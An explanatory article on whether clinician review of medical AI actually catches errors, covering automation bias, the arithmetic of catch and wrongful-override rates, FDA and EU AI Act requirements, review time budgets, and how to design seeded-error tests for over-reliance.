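# Testing whether human oversight of clinical AI works: over-reliance, workflow simulation, pause conditions and dignity in care

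## Why an accurate system can still be unsafe in use

Clinical AI is software that produces a finding, prediction, recommendation or draft for use in patient care. One program marks suspected fractures on X-rays, another estimates which ward patients are developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and another writes up the consultation for the doctor to sign. Most licensed products read images. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025, and found that 78% were radiology devices.

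In most uses, a clinician looks at the system's output and accepts, changes or rejects it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls this clinician the "final filter". It adds that this arrangement assumes people will review the output well and consistently, which they do not always do. The arrangement is a form of human oversight, in which a person, the reviewer, has the job of noticing, correcting or stopping the system's mistakes. EU law requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

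Developers mostly test the software without the person who reviews its output. Sociotechnical validation means testing the system together with the people, tasks, time, equipment and rules around it, and the two kinds of test can produce quite different results.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Developers usually test the software on stored cases for which experts have already determined the right answer. They then calculate its sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and its specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

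IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina, won FDA approval after a large observational trial on newly collected cases. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses it as its worked example. The developers fixed their thresholds in advance, at 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, and compared the system's output with the majority verdict of three experts who had not seen that output. The sensitivity threshold was above the 33% to 73% that ophthalmologists reach under similar conditions. But the trial did not test whether a diagnosis in a primary care clinic got patients to a specialist sooner or slowed the disease. The paper concludes that the benefit to patients remained a hypothesis.

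Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The main measure in 28 of those trials was accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and three measured something patients would feel, such as survival or the ability to function. The search relied heavily on trial links in the FDA's summary pages, so it probably missed some trials, though hardly enough to change the overall finding. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites an earlier review of 903 devices, in which 2% of the clinical investigations were randomised trials.

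When researchers test clinicians and software together, the software's accuracy carries over only in part. In the 2026 *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the language model GPT-5 on its own had the right diagnosis among its top three in 77.1% of difficult kidney cases. Clinicians reached 57.5% with the model's suggestions and 37.2% without them. The suggestions clearly helped, but a reader who saw only the model's own score would have expected far better results in the clinic.

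*PROTEUS* (2024) tested, in real patients, software that interprets stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart under exertion. Earlier studies with stored scans had found that the software made readers more accurate and more confident. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a 2026 review, reports that the investigators randomised 2,341 patients at 20 British hospitals to test whether doctors with the software sent the right people for an invasive examination of the coronary arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, doctors with the software scored 0.63 and doctors without it 0.55. The uncertainty around the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, and the trial failed to show that the software was no worse than usual care. According to Medicom, a publisher of medical conference reports, the investigators attributed this to a low referral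 rate, 8% of patients instead of the 15% they had planned for, which seems a fair explanation. The result is not evidence of harm, but even with more than two thousand patients, the trial left it unclear whether software that had done well on stored scans improved doctors' referral decisions.

### The vocabulary of relying on a machine

Most of the terms for problems between people and automated systems are older than clinical AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces automation bias to research on aviation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers of industrial process control automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, with less practice than before. She called this one of the "ironies of automation". Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, see the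 same pattern in hospitals, where companies develop an algorithm in isolation and then add a clinician as a late "bolt-on". The clinician either checks everything, repeating much of the work the software was supposed to save, or accepts some of the output without checking it.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, in a case the person would have got right without it. For example, a radiologist who would have spotted a hairline fracture unaided reports the film as clear because the software marked it as clear. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning that a patient's kidneys cannot cope with the usual dose. A radiologist who would have missed the fracture anyway has not over-relied on the software, so a test can identify over-reliance only if it also measures how reviewers perform without the software.

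Automation bias and automation complacency help explain why people over-rely on AI. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. For example, a doctor trusts a low sepsis score even though the patient is confused, sweating and breathing fast. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable. For example, after three months of faultless drafts, a doctor signs discharge letters without comparing the drug list with the chart. AHRQ points out that people are more likely to over-rely on better software, because a clinician who almost never meets an error stops looking for one.

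Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automation complacency* how software that a vendor sells as decision support can end up making the decisions, because clinicians are short of time and its reasoning is too opaque to check. In their example, a program for planning hospital discharge determines that a patient who cannot walk on level ground can go home with physiotherapy. The program has no information that the patient's home is up several flights of stairs.

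Researchers also divide the resulting errors into commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as withholding a drug the patient needs because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together when no alert appears. Participants made both kinds in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with simple rule-based alerts. Review is an especially weak protection against omission errors because there is no alert to review.

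### The arithmetic of review

Whether a reviewer makes care safer depends on three rates. The error rate, *e*, is the share of cases in which the system is wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. People tend to forget *w*, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, includes the risks of human intervention among those that oversight has to reduce.

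Two groups of errors remain after review. Some are the system's own errors that the reviewer missed, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The others are new ones that the reviewer made out of right answers, a share (1 − *e*)*w*. Together:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Take 1,000 cases and a system that is wrong in 5% of them, so that 50 outputs are wrong and 950 are right.

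| Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | System errors missed | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | about 20 |
| 30% | 1% | 35 | 9.5 | about 45 |
| 30% | 3% | 35 | 28.5 | about 64 |

With the last reviewer, care contains more errors than the 50 the software would have made alone. Even in the first row, the reviewer made nearly half of the remaining errors.

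Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than he or she spoils right ones, which means *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. Equivalently, *c* must exceed *w* multiplied by (1 − *e*)/*e*. This multiplier is 19 for a system that is wrong in 5% of cases and 99 for one that is wrong in 1%. At 1%, a reviewer who spoils one right output in a hundred must correct more than 99% of the wrong ones, and a reviewer who spoils two in a hundred increases errors even if he or she corrects every wrong one. Better software may therefore make oversight harder, because the reviewer has to be more discriminating as errors get rarer, while complacency may make the same reviewer less so.

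Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, derived a more general form of this condition and tested it on seven clinical datasets, five of which used a simulated AI. In each dataset, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In four of the seven, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone.

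The rates here are calculated from counts in two datasets. In the first, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was wrong about 20% of the time. They caught 66% of its errors but also overrode 20% of its right answers. They corrected 203 wrong answers and changed 249 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 80% for the AI alone to 77% after review. In the second, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. They caught only 42% of its errors, but they overrode only between 5% and 6% of its right answers, and accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A validation report that gave only the share of errors caught would have ranked the radiologists higher, even though their review reduced accuracy.

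The knee data also show that radiologists can miss an AI error without over-relying on the AI. The radiologists accepted 103 wrong outputs. In 82 of those readings, they had made the same mistake before they saw the AI's answer. In the other 21, they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. By far the largest loss was the 238 readings in which radiologists were wrong at first, saw the AI's correct answer, and kept their own. Under-reliance therefore seems to fit the knee readings better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

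Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same reluctance to change answers across ten datasets, four of them medical. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure offers little reassurance, because people are slow to leave an answer they have already committed to, and experiments that show clinicians the advice along with the case have produced much more over-reliance.

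The break-even condition compares review with the software running alone, which nobody proposes for most clinical tasks. The knee radiologists scored 76% unaided and 77% with the AI, a small gain for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. But the software scored higher alone, so adding the review step lowered the score. A sound test needs to measure the software alone, the clinician alone and the two together.

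The formula also makes two assumptions that rarely hold exactly. The first is that all errors are equally harmful. If reviewers catch missed cancers but add unnecessary recalls, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad, the multiplier at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 1.9, and even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. If reviewers mostly dismiss correct alarms, the weighting counts against them instead, because they add missed cancers. The second assumption is that a caught error leads to the right decision. A reviewer may notice a problem but choose the wrong treatment, or raise the alarm with a colleague who does nothing. In the table's first row, if only half of the errors the reviewer notices end in the right decision, the effective catch rate drops from 80% to 40% and the number of remaining errors rises from 20 to about 40.

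### Judging the whole arrangement of care

These rates depend on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. If the reviewer has half the time per case, or a screen that hides the original scan, *c* and *w* will probably change even if the code stays the same. McCradden and colleagues compare clinical AI to drugs. Whether a drug helps, does nothing or is toxic depends on the illness, the dose, the schedule and the patient, and a clinical trial tests the drug together with those settings. They call the combination an "intervention ensemble" and want hospitals and regulators to judge clinical AI in the same way.

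They list six elements: a defined use that explains how the system is supposed to help patients or the health service; a specification of the task, including how the output enters clinical decisions; performance thresholds that matter clinically; evidence of how the system performs in different groups of patients; the conditions and limits of use; and a plan for monitoring. The list is useful, but it omits the reviewer's own performance, so one could complete all six elements without measuring a catch rate.

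The case for looking this widely is strongest when the software solves the wrong problem. Habli and colleagues imagine a company selling a hospital an AI that recognises deteriorating patients. Existing systems without AI already recognise many of these patients. Care often fails at the next step, when somebody has to escalate treatment, and a more accurate detector doesn't fix that.

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* summarises a randomised trial that gives some support to the idea that accuracy alone does not determine how well a system works in use. The trial tested software that searches patient records for signs of dementia. Used alone, the software did not raise the rate of new diagnoses (10.3%, against 12.4% without it). When clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients, the rate rose to 15.4%. The questionnaire may account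 for most of that increase, because these figures alone do not separate its effect from the software's. Either way, no one could have predicted from the software's accuracy on stored records which arrangement would find more patients.

Research on clinicians working with AI only partly reflects this way of thinking. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. The results favoured the combination of clinician and AI in 121 of them (86%). Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as a success rate. It mixes accuracy with speed and user acceptance, so a study could count as favourable because clinicians liked the tool. Many of the studies also took place in controlled settings, and the literature probably over-represents positive results.

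Eighty-six of the 140 studies compared people with and without AI. Diagnosis was the largest field, with 88 studies, and their most common main measure was accuracy. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made the comparison, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Readers of the other 31 cannot check whether human review improved on the AI's results. Few studies used patient outcomes, even in research on treatment, where 4 of 26 did. Thirty-one studies discussed risks to patient safety, but few included those risks in the main evaluation, and almost none tested whether clinicians lose skills through long use of AI.

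Fifty-seven studies measured trust, 41 of them by asking people how they felt about the system. Seventeen looked at what people did with the advice. Only six compared people's trust with whether the system was right, the kind of comparison needed to calculate a catch rate and a wrongful override rate.

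## Turning "a clinician reviews it" into claims that can be tested

To measure a catch rate, a validation team has to know which errors the reviewer is supposed to catch. A policy that "a clinician reviews every output" doesn't specify them. A hospital can comply with it even if its clinicians open each output for two seconds and click "accept", so no finding about missed errors could show that the policy had failed.

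*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, argues that institutions should specify oversight instead of assuming it exists. They should decide who reviews the output and when, what information and room for independent judgment the reviewer has, what power the reviewer has to override or reverse a decision, and how staff record the review. A test also needs a list of the errors that matter and the minimum number of them the reviewer must catch.

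Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft the list of medicines in its discharge letters, and a ward pharmacist checks every draft. The hospital could write its claim like this:

> Before the patient leaves the ward, the pharmacist on duty corrects at least 90% of the drafts that omit a regular medicine, include one the ward has stopped, or give a wrong dose, and introduces errors into no more than 1% of correct drafts. The pharmacist has the drug chart and the family doctor's list open beside the draft, and can change the draft or hold the letter without asking anyone.

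The 90% catch rate follows from the error rate the hospital will accept. Suppose the model gets 5% of lists wrong, pharmacists writing lists by hand get 15 in 1,000 wrong, and the hospital wants the new arrangement to do no worse. If the pharmacist wrongly overrides 1% of the model's correct drafts, that adds 9.5 errors per 1,000 drafts, so the pharmacist can miss at most 5.5 of the model's 50 errors. The catch rate therefore has to be at least 89%. If pharmacists working by hand made only nine errors in 1,000, no catch rate would be high enough, and the hospital would have to reduce the wrongful override rate first.

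If the reviewer is specified as "the pharmacist on duty", a pharmacist has to do the checking at weekends too. If a junior doctor does it on Saturdays, a test with pharmacists doesn't show how well the Saturday checks work.

The deadline matters because some systems act before anyone checks their output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" use, in which staff decide whether to use each output, from "human-on-the-loop" use, in which the AI acts and staff check afterwards. If the letter goes out automatically and the pharmacist reads it the next morning, the patient may already have taken the wrong dose. The hospital should count errors caught this late separately.

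It should also list the errors the reviewer cannot catch. If a patient takes ibuprofen from the supermarket and nobody has recorded it, a pharmacist who compares documents will not notice that it is missing. Somebody has to ask the patient, which is a separate job from comparing documents.

### Four conditions for effective review

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (2026), a commentary from Duke Health and Erasmus MC, that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to oversight. They name four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. For the pharmacist, the conditions could become these tests:

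| Condition | Statement to test | Evidence that would satisfy it | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Every pharmacist who checks drafts knows which mistakes the model tends to make and which records it cannot see | Pharmacists find typical mistakes in a set of sample drafts when they have all the time they want | Everyone has completed the training, but few can say where the model gets its information |
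| Time | On a busy shift, the pharmacist has as long for each draft as a proper check takes | Timed checks, set against the rota and the number of drafts | Checks get shorter as work piles up, or end before anyone could have read the chart |
| Authority | Any pharmacist on duty can reject a draft without permission or penalty | A written rule, and records of junior staff using it | Staff have to justify rejecting a draft but not accepting one |
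| Ability to intervene | A correction reaches everyone who will act on the letter, and the ward can work without the model | Staff follow test corrections through to the family doctor's copy, and complete discharges with the model off | The family doctor receives the uncorrected draft, or nobody on the ward can switch the model off |

Reviewers need to know different things about different tools. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a clinician using image-reading software should at least know how well it performed in validation, how it tends to fail, and which groups of patients supplied its training data. With decision-support software, the clinician should know which inputs are estimates and what the result assumes. For example, a predicted reduction in risk may assume that the patient takes every dose. With a tool that writes text, the clinician mainly needs to know what it may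 have left out or reworded. This matters most to the pharmacist, because a medicine list can look complete when a medicine is missing.

Training records are weak evidence of any of this. In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Roanne van Voorst drew on roundtables with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers, and concluded that oversight gets worse when clinicians lack digital literacy, though roundtables cannot show by how much. Having clinicians review a set of sample drafts gives a hospital better evidence and helps it find out why they miss mistakes. For example, if a pharmacist misses typical mistakes even with unlimited time, extra staff will not solve the problem.

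Clinicians who are allowed to override an AI tool may still find it harder than accepting the output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. No rule forbids overriding it, but a doctor who does so has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and is liable for the delay if the nodule turns out to be cancer. A tester should therefore compare the steps, minutes and personal risk involved in accepting an output with those involved in rejecting it. Oversight fails more plainly when overriding is impossible, as it was for assessors using an Australian algorithm for assessing care needs.

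A clinician may also be allowed to reject an output but unable to stop its effects. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, asks that clinicians be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that they must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. A pharmacist who cannot produce a medicines list without the model will probably hesitate to switch it off.

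Even when all four conditions hold, the reviewer may still miss most errors, because someone with plenty of time and authority may simply trust the draft. A commentary also cannot establish how much each condition increases the share of errors caught. The conditions are most useful as easy first checks, because a hospital that fails one has found a problem with its oversight without running an experiment.

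A signature proves none of the four. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of studies of AI in nursing, points out that a signature records a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight. Similarly, it notes that experts who score a system's outputs afterwards are validating the software, and their scores do not show what a nurse would have noticed during a shift.

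Routine records of edits, rejections and acceptances are better evidence, although a low rejection rate could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers. If the hospital knows the model's error rate from a separate audit, it can calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of drafts and pharmacists change 2%. Even if every change corrected a real error, they caught only 40% of the errors, which disproves a claim that they catch 90%.

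### Working out a time budget

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to check, because it takes arithmetic, not an experiment. If a shift has 40 drafts and each needs four minutes of proper checking, the pharmacist needs 160 minutes. If the rota allows 60, each draft gets 90 seconds and the claim fails.

The same figures limit the catch rate. In 60 minutes, the pharmacist can properly check 15 of the 40 drafts, or 37.5%. If nothing marks out the wrong drafts in advance, those 15 will contain on average 37.5% of the errors, and even a flawless checker will catch no more than that. A pharmacist who finds 80% of the errors in the drafts he or she checks ends up with an overall catch rate of 30%. In general, for *n* outputs that each need *t* minutes, and a reviewer who has *T* minutes:

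highest possible catch rate = *T* / (*nt*), whenever *T* is less than *nt*

The limit applies to proper checks. A pharmacist who spends 90 seconds on each of the 40 drafts might do better or worse, and the hospital could test this. But it would then be testing a quicker check than the one it had planned, and would have to rewrite its claim.

The four minutes should come from timing pharmacists who have no other work waiting. Some of the drafts they check should contain errors, because those take longer. If two of the 40 drafts are wrong and each leads to ten minutes of phone calls, the pharmacist needs 180 minutes instead of 160. Averages over a shift also hide the busy periods. If 12 drafts arrive in the hour before noon, checking them takes 48 minutes, and the pharmacist probably has other work to do then.

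Managers should compare this budget with the business case for the software. If writing a list by hand takes five minutes, 40 lists take 200 minutes. Checking 40 model drafts at four minutes each takes 160 minutes, which saves 40 minutes per shift. If the business case assumes savings of 140 minutes, only 60 minutes remain for checking, so the hospital cannot achieve those savings and also spend four minutes on each draft. It can add 100 minutes of pharmacist time, send fewer drafts through the model, or show that a shorter check catches as many errors.

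Passing the time budget proves much less than failing it, because a pharmacist with 160 free minutes on the rota has time for a proper check but may still spend that time on something else.

### What the FDA expects of a reviewer

The FDA's main statement on clinicians checking software is *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance explains which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's device rules.

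Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, so software that reads images remains a device however well a clinician can check it. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing that person's judgment. Under Criterion 4, it must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The prospect of human review is therefore one reason for not regulating a product as a device.

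For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended user and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show information specific to the patient, including missing or unexpected data. These recommendations mostly concern what the reviewer needs to know.

Under the FDA's guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The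 FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

A larger gap is that the exclusion covers urgent decisions but not overloaded reviewers. The pharmacist's decision can wait an hour, but the pharmacist still has only 90 seconds to spend on it. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software lists treatments for kidney failure, and its intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The guidance does not call for checking whether that expectation holds in a particular hospital.

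The FDA guidance also does not require proof that reviewers catch errors. It says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, and its recommendations are not binding. A developer could follow every recommendation in it and still sell software whose users accept every wrong output, because Criterion 4 concerns what the software is intended to let users do. Software that remains a device faces other FDA requirements, which this guidance does not cover.

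### What EU law expects, and when

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

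Three of van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions clearly appear here. The fourth, time, is missing unless it counts as "support". *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends both dashboards that explain the output and fixed procedures for overriding it. These may help, but a pharmacist with 90 seconds per draft has little time to read a dashboard.

Article 9 comes closer to requiring proof. Providers must test high-risk systems before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must ensure that the systems meet the Act's other requirements, including Article 14. This could be read as requiring tests of oversight with real users, but a provider satisfies Article 14 by building a system that people *can* oversee effectively. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require a hospital to show that its own reviewers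 notice errors under its working conditions.

These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

Most medical AI will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic and decision-support software. Parliament had proposed applying the AI requirements through the device rules alone, and the industry association MedTech Europe confirms in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had lobbied for a single route of that kind.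 Machinery got such an arrangement, but medical devices remain directly under the Act.

The amendment does allow the Commission to limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where the law covering a product already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases. As the law stands, it would have difficulty arguing that the device rules meet this standard for human oversight. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, compared the two sets of rules and found no specific oversight requirement in the device regulation. However, the Commission has proposed a revision of the device rules that would apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

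A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys a device in 2029 may therefore get one that never had to satisfy Article 14. (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives a separate deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may cover some public hospitals.) The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so an organisation can comply even if its reviewers lack the knowledge they need.

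### The argument that human review is mostly symbolic

Some researchers doubt that specifying clinician review more precisely would make it effective. In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a Viewpoint in the *Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that such review offers more symbolic reassurance than real protection. They give three connected reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Oversight that assumes a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. And clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly. This last problem is worst in poorer countries, where clinicians have too many patients to be continuously available to check a machine.

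"Symbolic" is too strong as a general description. The endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' data, for instance, improved on the AI's accuracy. But they were taking part in a study, and a ward that fails its time budget may well be closer to what the Viewpoint describes.

The point about groups of patients is harder to answer because it applies even to an excellent reviewer. Suppose software misses 10% of cases of a disease in most patients, but 20% in patients from one minority. A doctor who sees 20 patients from that minority with the disease each year can expect four misses instead of two. Even if the software were no worse for this group, chance would produce four or more misses in about 13% of years, and the doctor will not hear about every miss. Each error looks ordinary, so the pattern appears only when someone combines the results of many reviewers and compares the groups.

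Toro-Tobon and colleagues raise a different complaint, that clinician review is unfair to clinicians. They argue that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the work of law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians.

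There is still a good case for keeping clinicians responsible. They often know things the software does not, such as whether there are stairs in front of a patient's home. Patients also want a person who answers for the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. A participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted a human in the loop "to ensure accountability and contextual understanding". In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of doctors said physicians should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations.

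These surveys record what people want from review, but they are not evidence that it catches errors. According to an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics, human correction is likely to make AI's results worse where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone. A reviewer in that situation is below the break-even point, and a hospital can measure whether this is the case for a given task.

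Much of the disagreement eases once responsibility and error detection are treated as separate claims. A doctor can remain responsible for explaining a decision and adapting it to the patient even if testing shows that he or she catches few of the software's errors. The hospital then has to stop counting the doctor's review as protection against those errors and find another safeguard. It also makes little sense to hold clinicians responsible for faults they could not have seen. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data or, working alone, detect that the software's performance has drifted. In the discharge example, the pharmacist can answer for the list in front of him or her, but the hospital has to find out whether the model omits more medicines for patients who speak little English, because no single pharmacist sees enough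 of these patients to tell.

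## Designing a test for over-reliance

A hospital that expects its pharmacists to correct 90% of the model's wrong discharge lists can check this with a seeded-error test. The tester deliberately mixes wrong outputs with right ones, doesn't tell the reviewers which are which, and counts how many of the wrong ones they correct.

### Building the test

The tester should start from errors the system really makes, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The hospital can find real errors by running the model on a few hundred past discharges and comparing its drafts with lists that pharmacists have checked. It can also run a silent trial, in which the model works on live data but the staff giving care cannot see its output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and used a working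 AI model to observe how they reacted to realistic mistakes. Many researchers simulate the AI instead, which is easier. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, seven of which used a simulated AI.

The next step is to rank the errors by harm. Omitting a blood thinner from the list can lead to a stroke, while omitting a vitamin tablet probably does nothing. Harm can also depend on the direction of the error. In Rosbach and colleagues' task, an overestimate can send a sample with too little tumour DNA for genetic testing, and the test may then miss a mutation. An underestimate usually does less damage. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI products, also sorts errors by how easily users can detect them and how much work they take to fix. The errors most worth seeding are harmful and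 hard to notice. If half the seeded errors were tenfold overdoses, which most pharmacists would spot, the overall catch rate could look good even if the pharmacists missed every omitted blood thinner. The tester should therefore report each type of error separately.

Each case then needs two versions, with the same patient, the same records, and drafts that differ only in the error. Two experts who haven't seen either draft should first agree on the correct list. Without matched versions, it is hard to tell whether reviewers are reacting to the error or to something else in the case. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 nurses and doctors were each given 21 short cases, with right and wrong recommendations in fixed positions. They trusted the wrong recommendations less,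 but the study could not attribute this to the errors alone, because the wrong recommendations also concerned different patients and came at different points in the sequence.

Participants should be the people who will check the AI's drafts in practice, including the junior doctor who does it on Saturdays. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers. Choudhury and colleagues recruited through a paid online panel and did not verify anyone's credentials. A hospital can easily do better by drawing names at random from the rota, which also avoids relying on volunteers who are unusually keen on AI.

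A computer should then randomly assign which version of each case each clinician sees, and in what order. Reviewers should know as much about the system as the hospital will tell staff at launch. They should not get feedback during the test unless the real job provides it. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and awarded or deducted points, but a pharmacist on a ward rarely finds out that quickly and may never find out.

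Finally, the tester records the reviewer's decision, how long it took, and which documents the reviewer opened. These records can show whether a pharmacist who signed the wrong list had opened the drug chart. Physiological sensors probably add little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents outside medicine, participants who noticed a hidden defect tended to spend longer on the task, but physiological measurements varied too much between people to be a good general indicator.

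The hospital should decide on its target, its analysis and how it will treat missing answers before anyone sees a result. In half of Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 decisions went unrecorded. The researchers counted these as rejections and found that participants rejected 16% of correct recommendations, compared with 13% when the missing answers were excluded.

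### Telling over-reliance from a hard case

Suppose pharmacists catch 70% of the AI-drafted medication lists that wrongly omit a blood thinner. If other pharmacists, writing lists from the same charts without the model, include the drug 95% of the time, the wrong drafts have added 25 errors per hundred cases, and the hospital should change how pharmacists use the drafts. If the pharmacists without the model include the drug only 72% of the time, the drafts have added just two errors per hundred cases. The main problem is then the chart, and a campaign against over-reliance would achieve little. Because the catch rate is 70% in both situations, only a comparison without AI can distinguish them.

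Researchers make this comparison in three main ways. The most common is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement, show the output, and then ask for a final decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this design, because it shows each time a reviewer abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. It suits workflows in which clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing the output. If the output will appear along with the case, the test probably underestimates over-reliance. In Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), untrained volunteers searched mammograms for cancers, with software that marked suspicious areas. They missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared with it.

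The first judgement also doesn't fully show how a reviewer would perform without AI. Kunar describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people who knew that computer marks would follow looked at less of the image on their first search than people who had no software. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed. A careless first look makes the reviewer's unaided performance seem worse than it is, so some errors caused by over-reliance look as if they were caused by the difficulty of the case.

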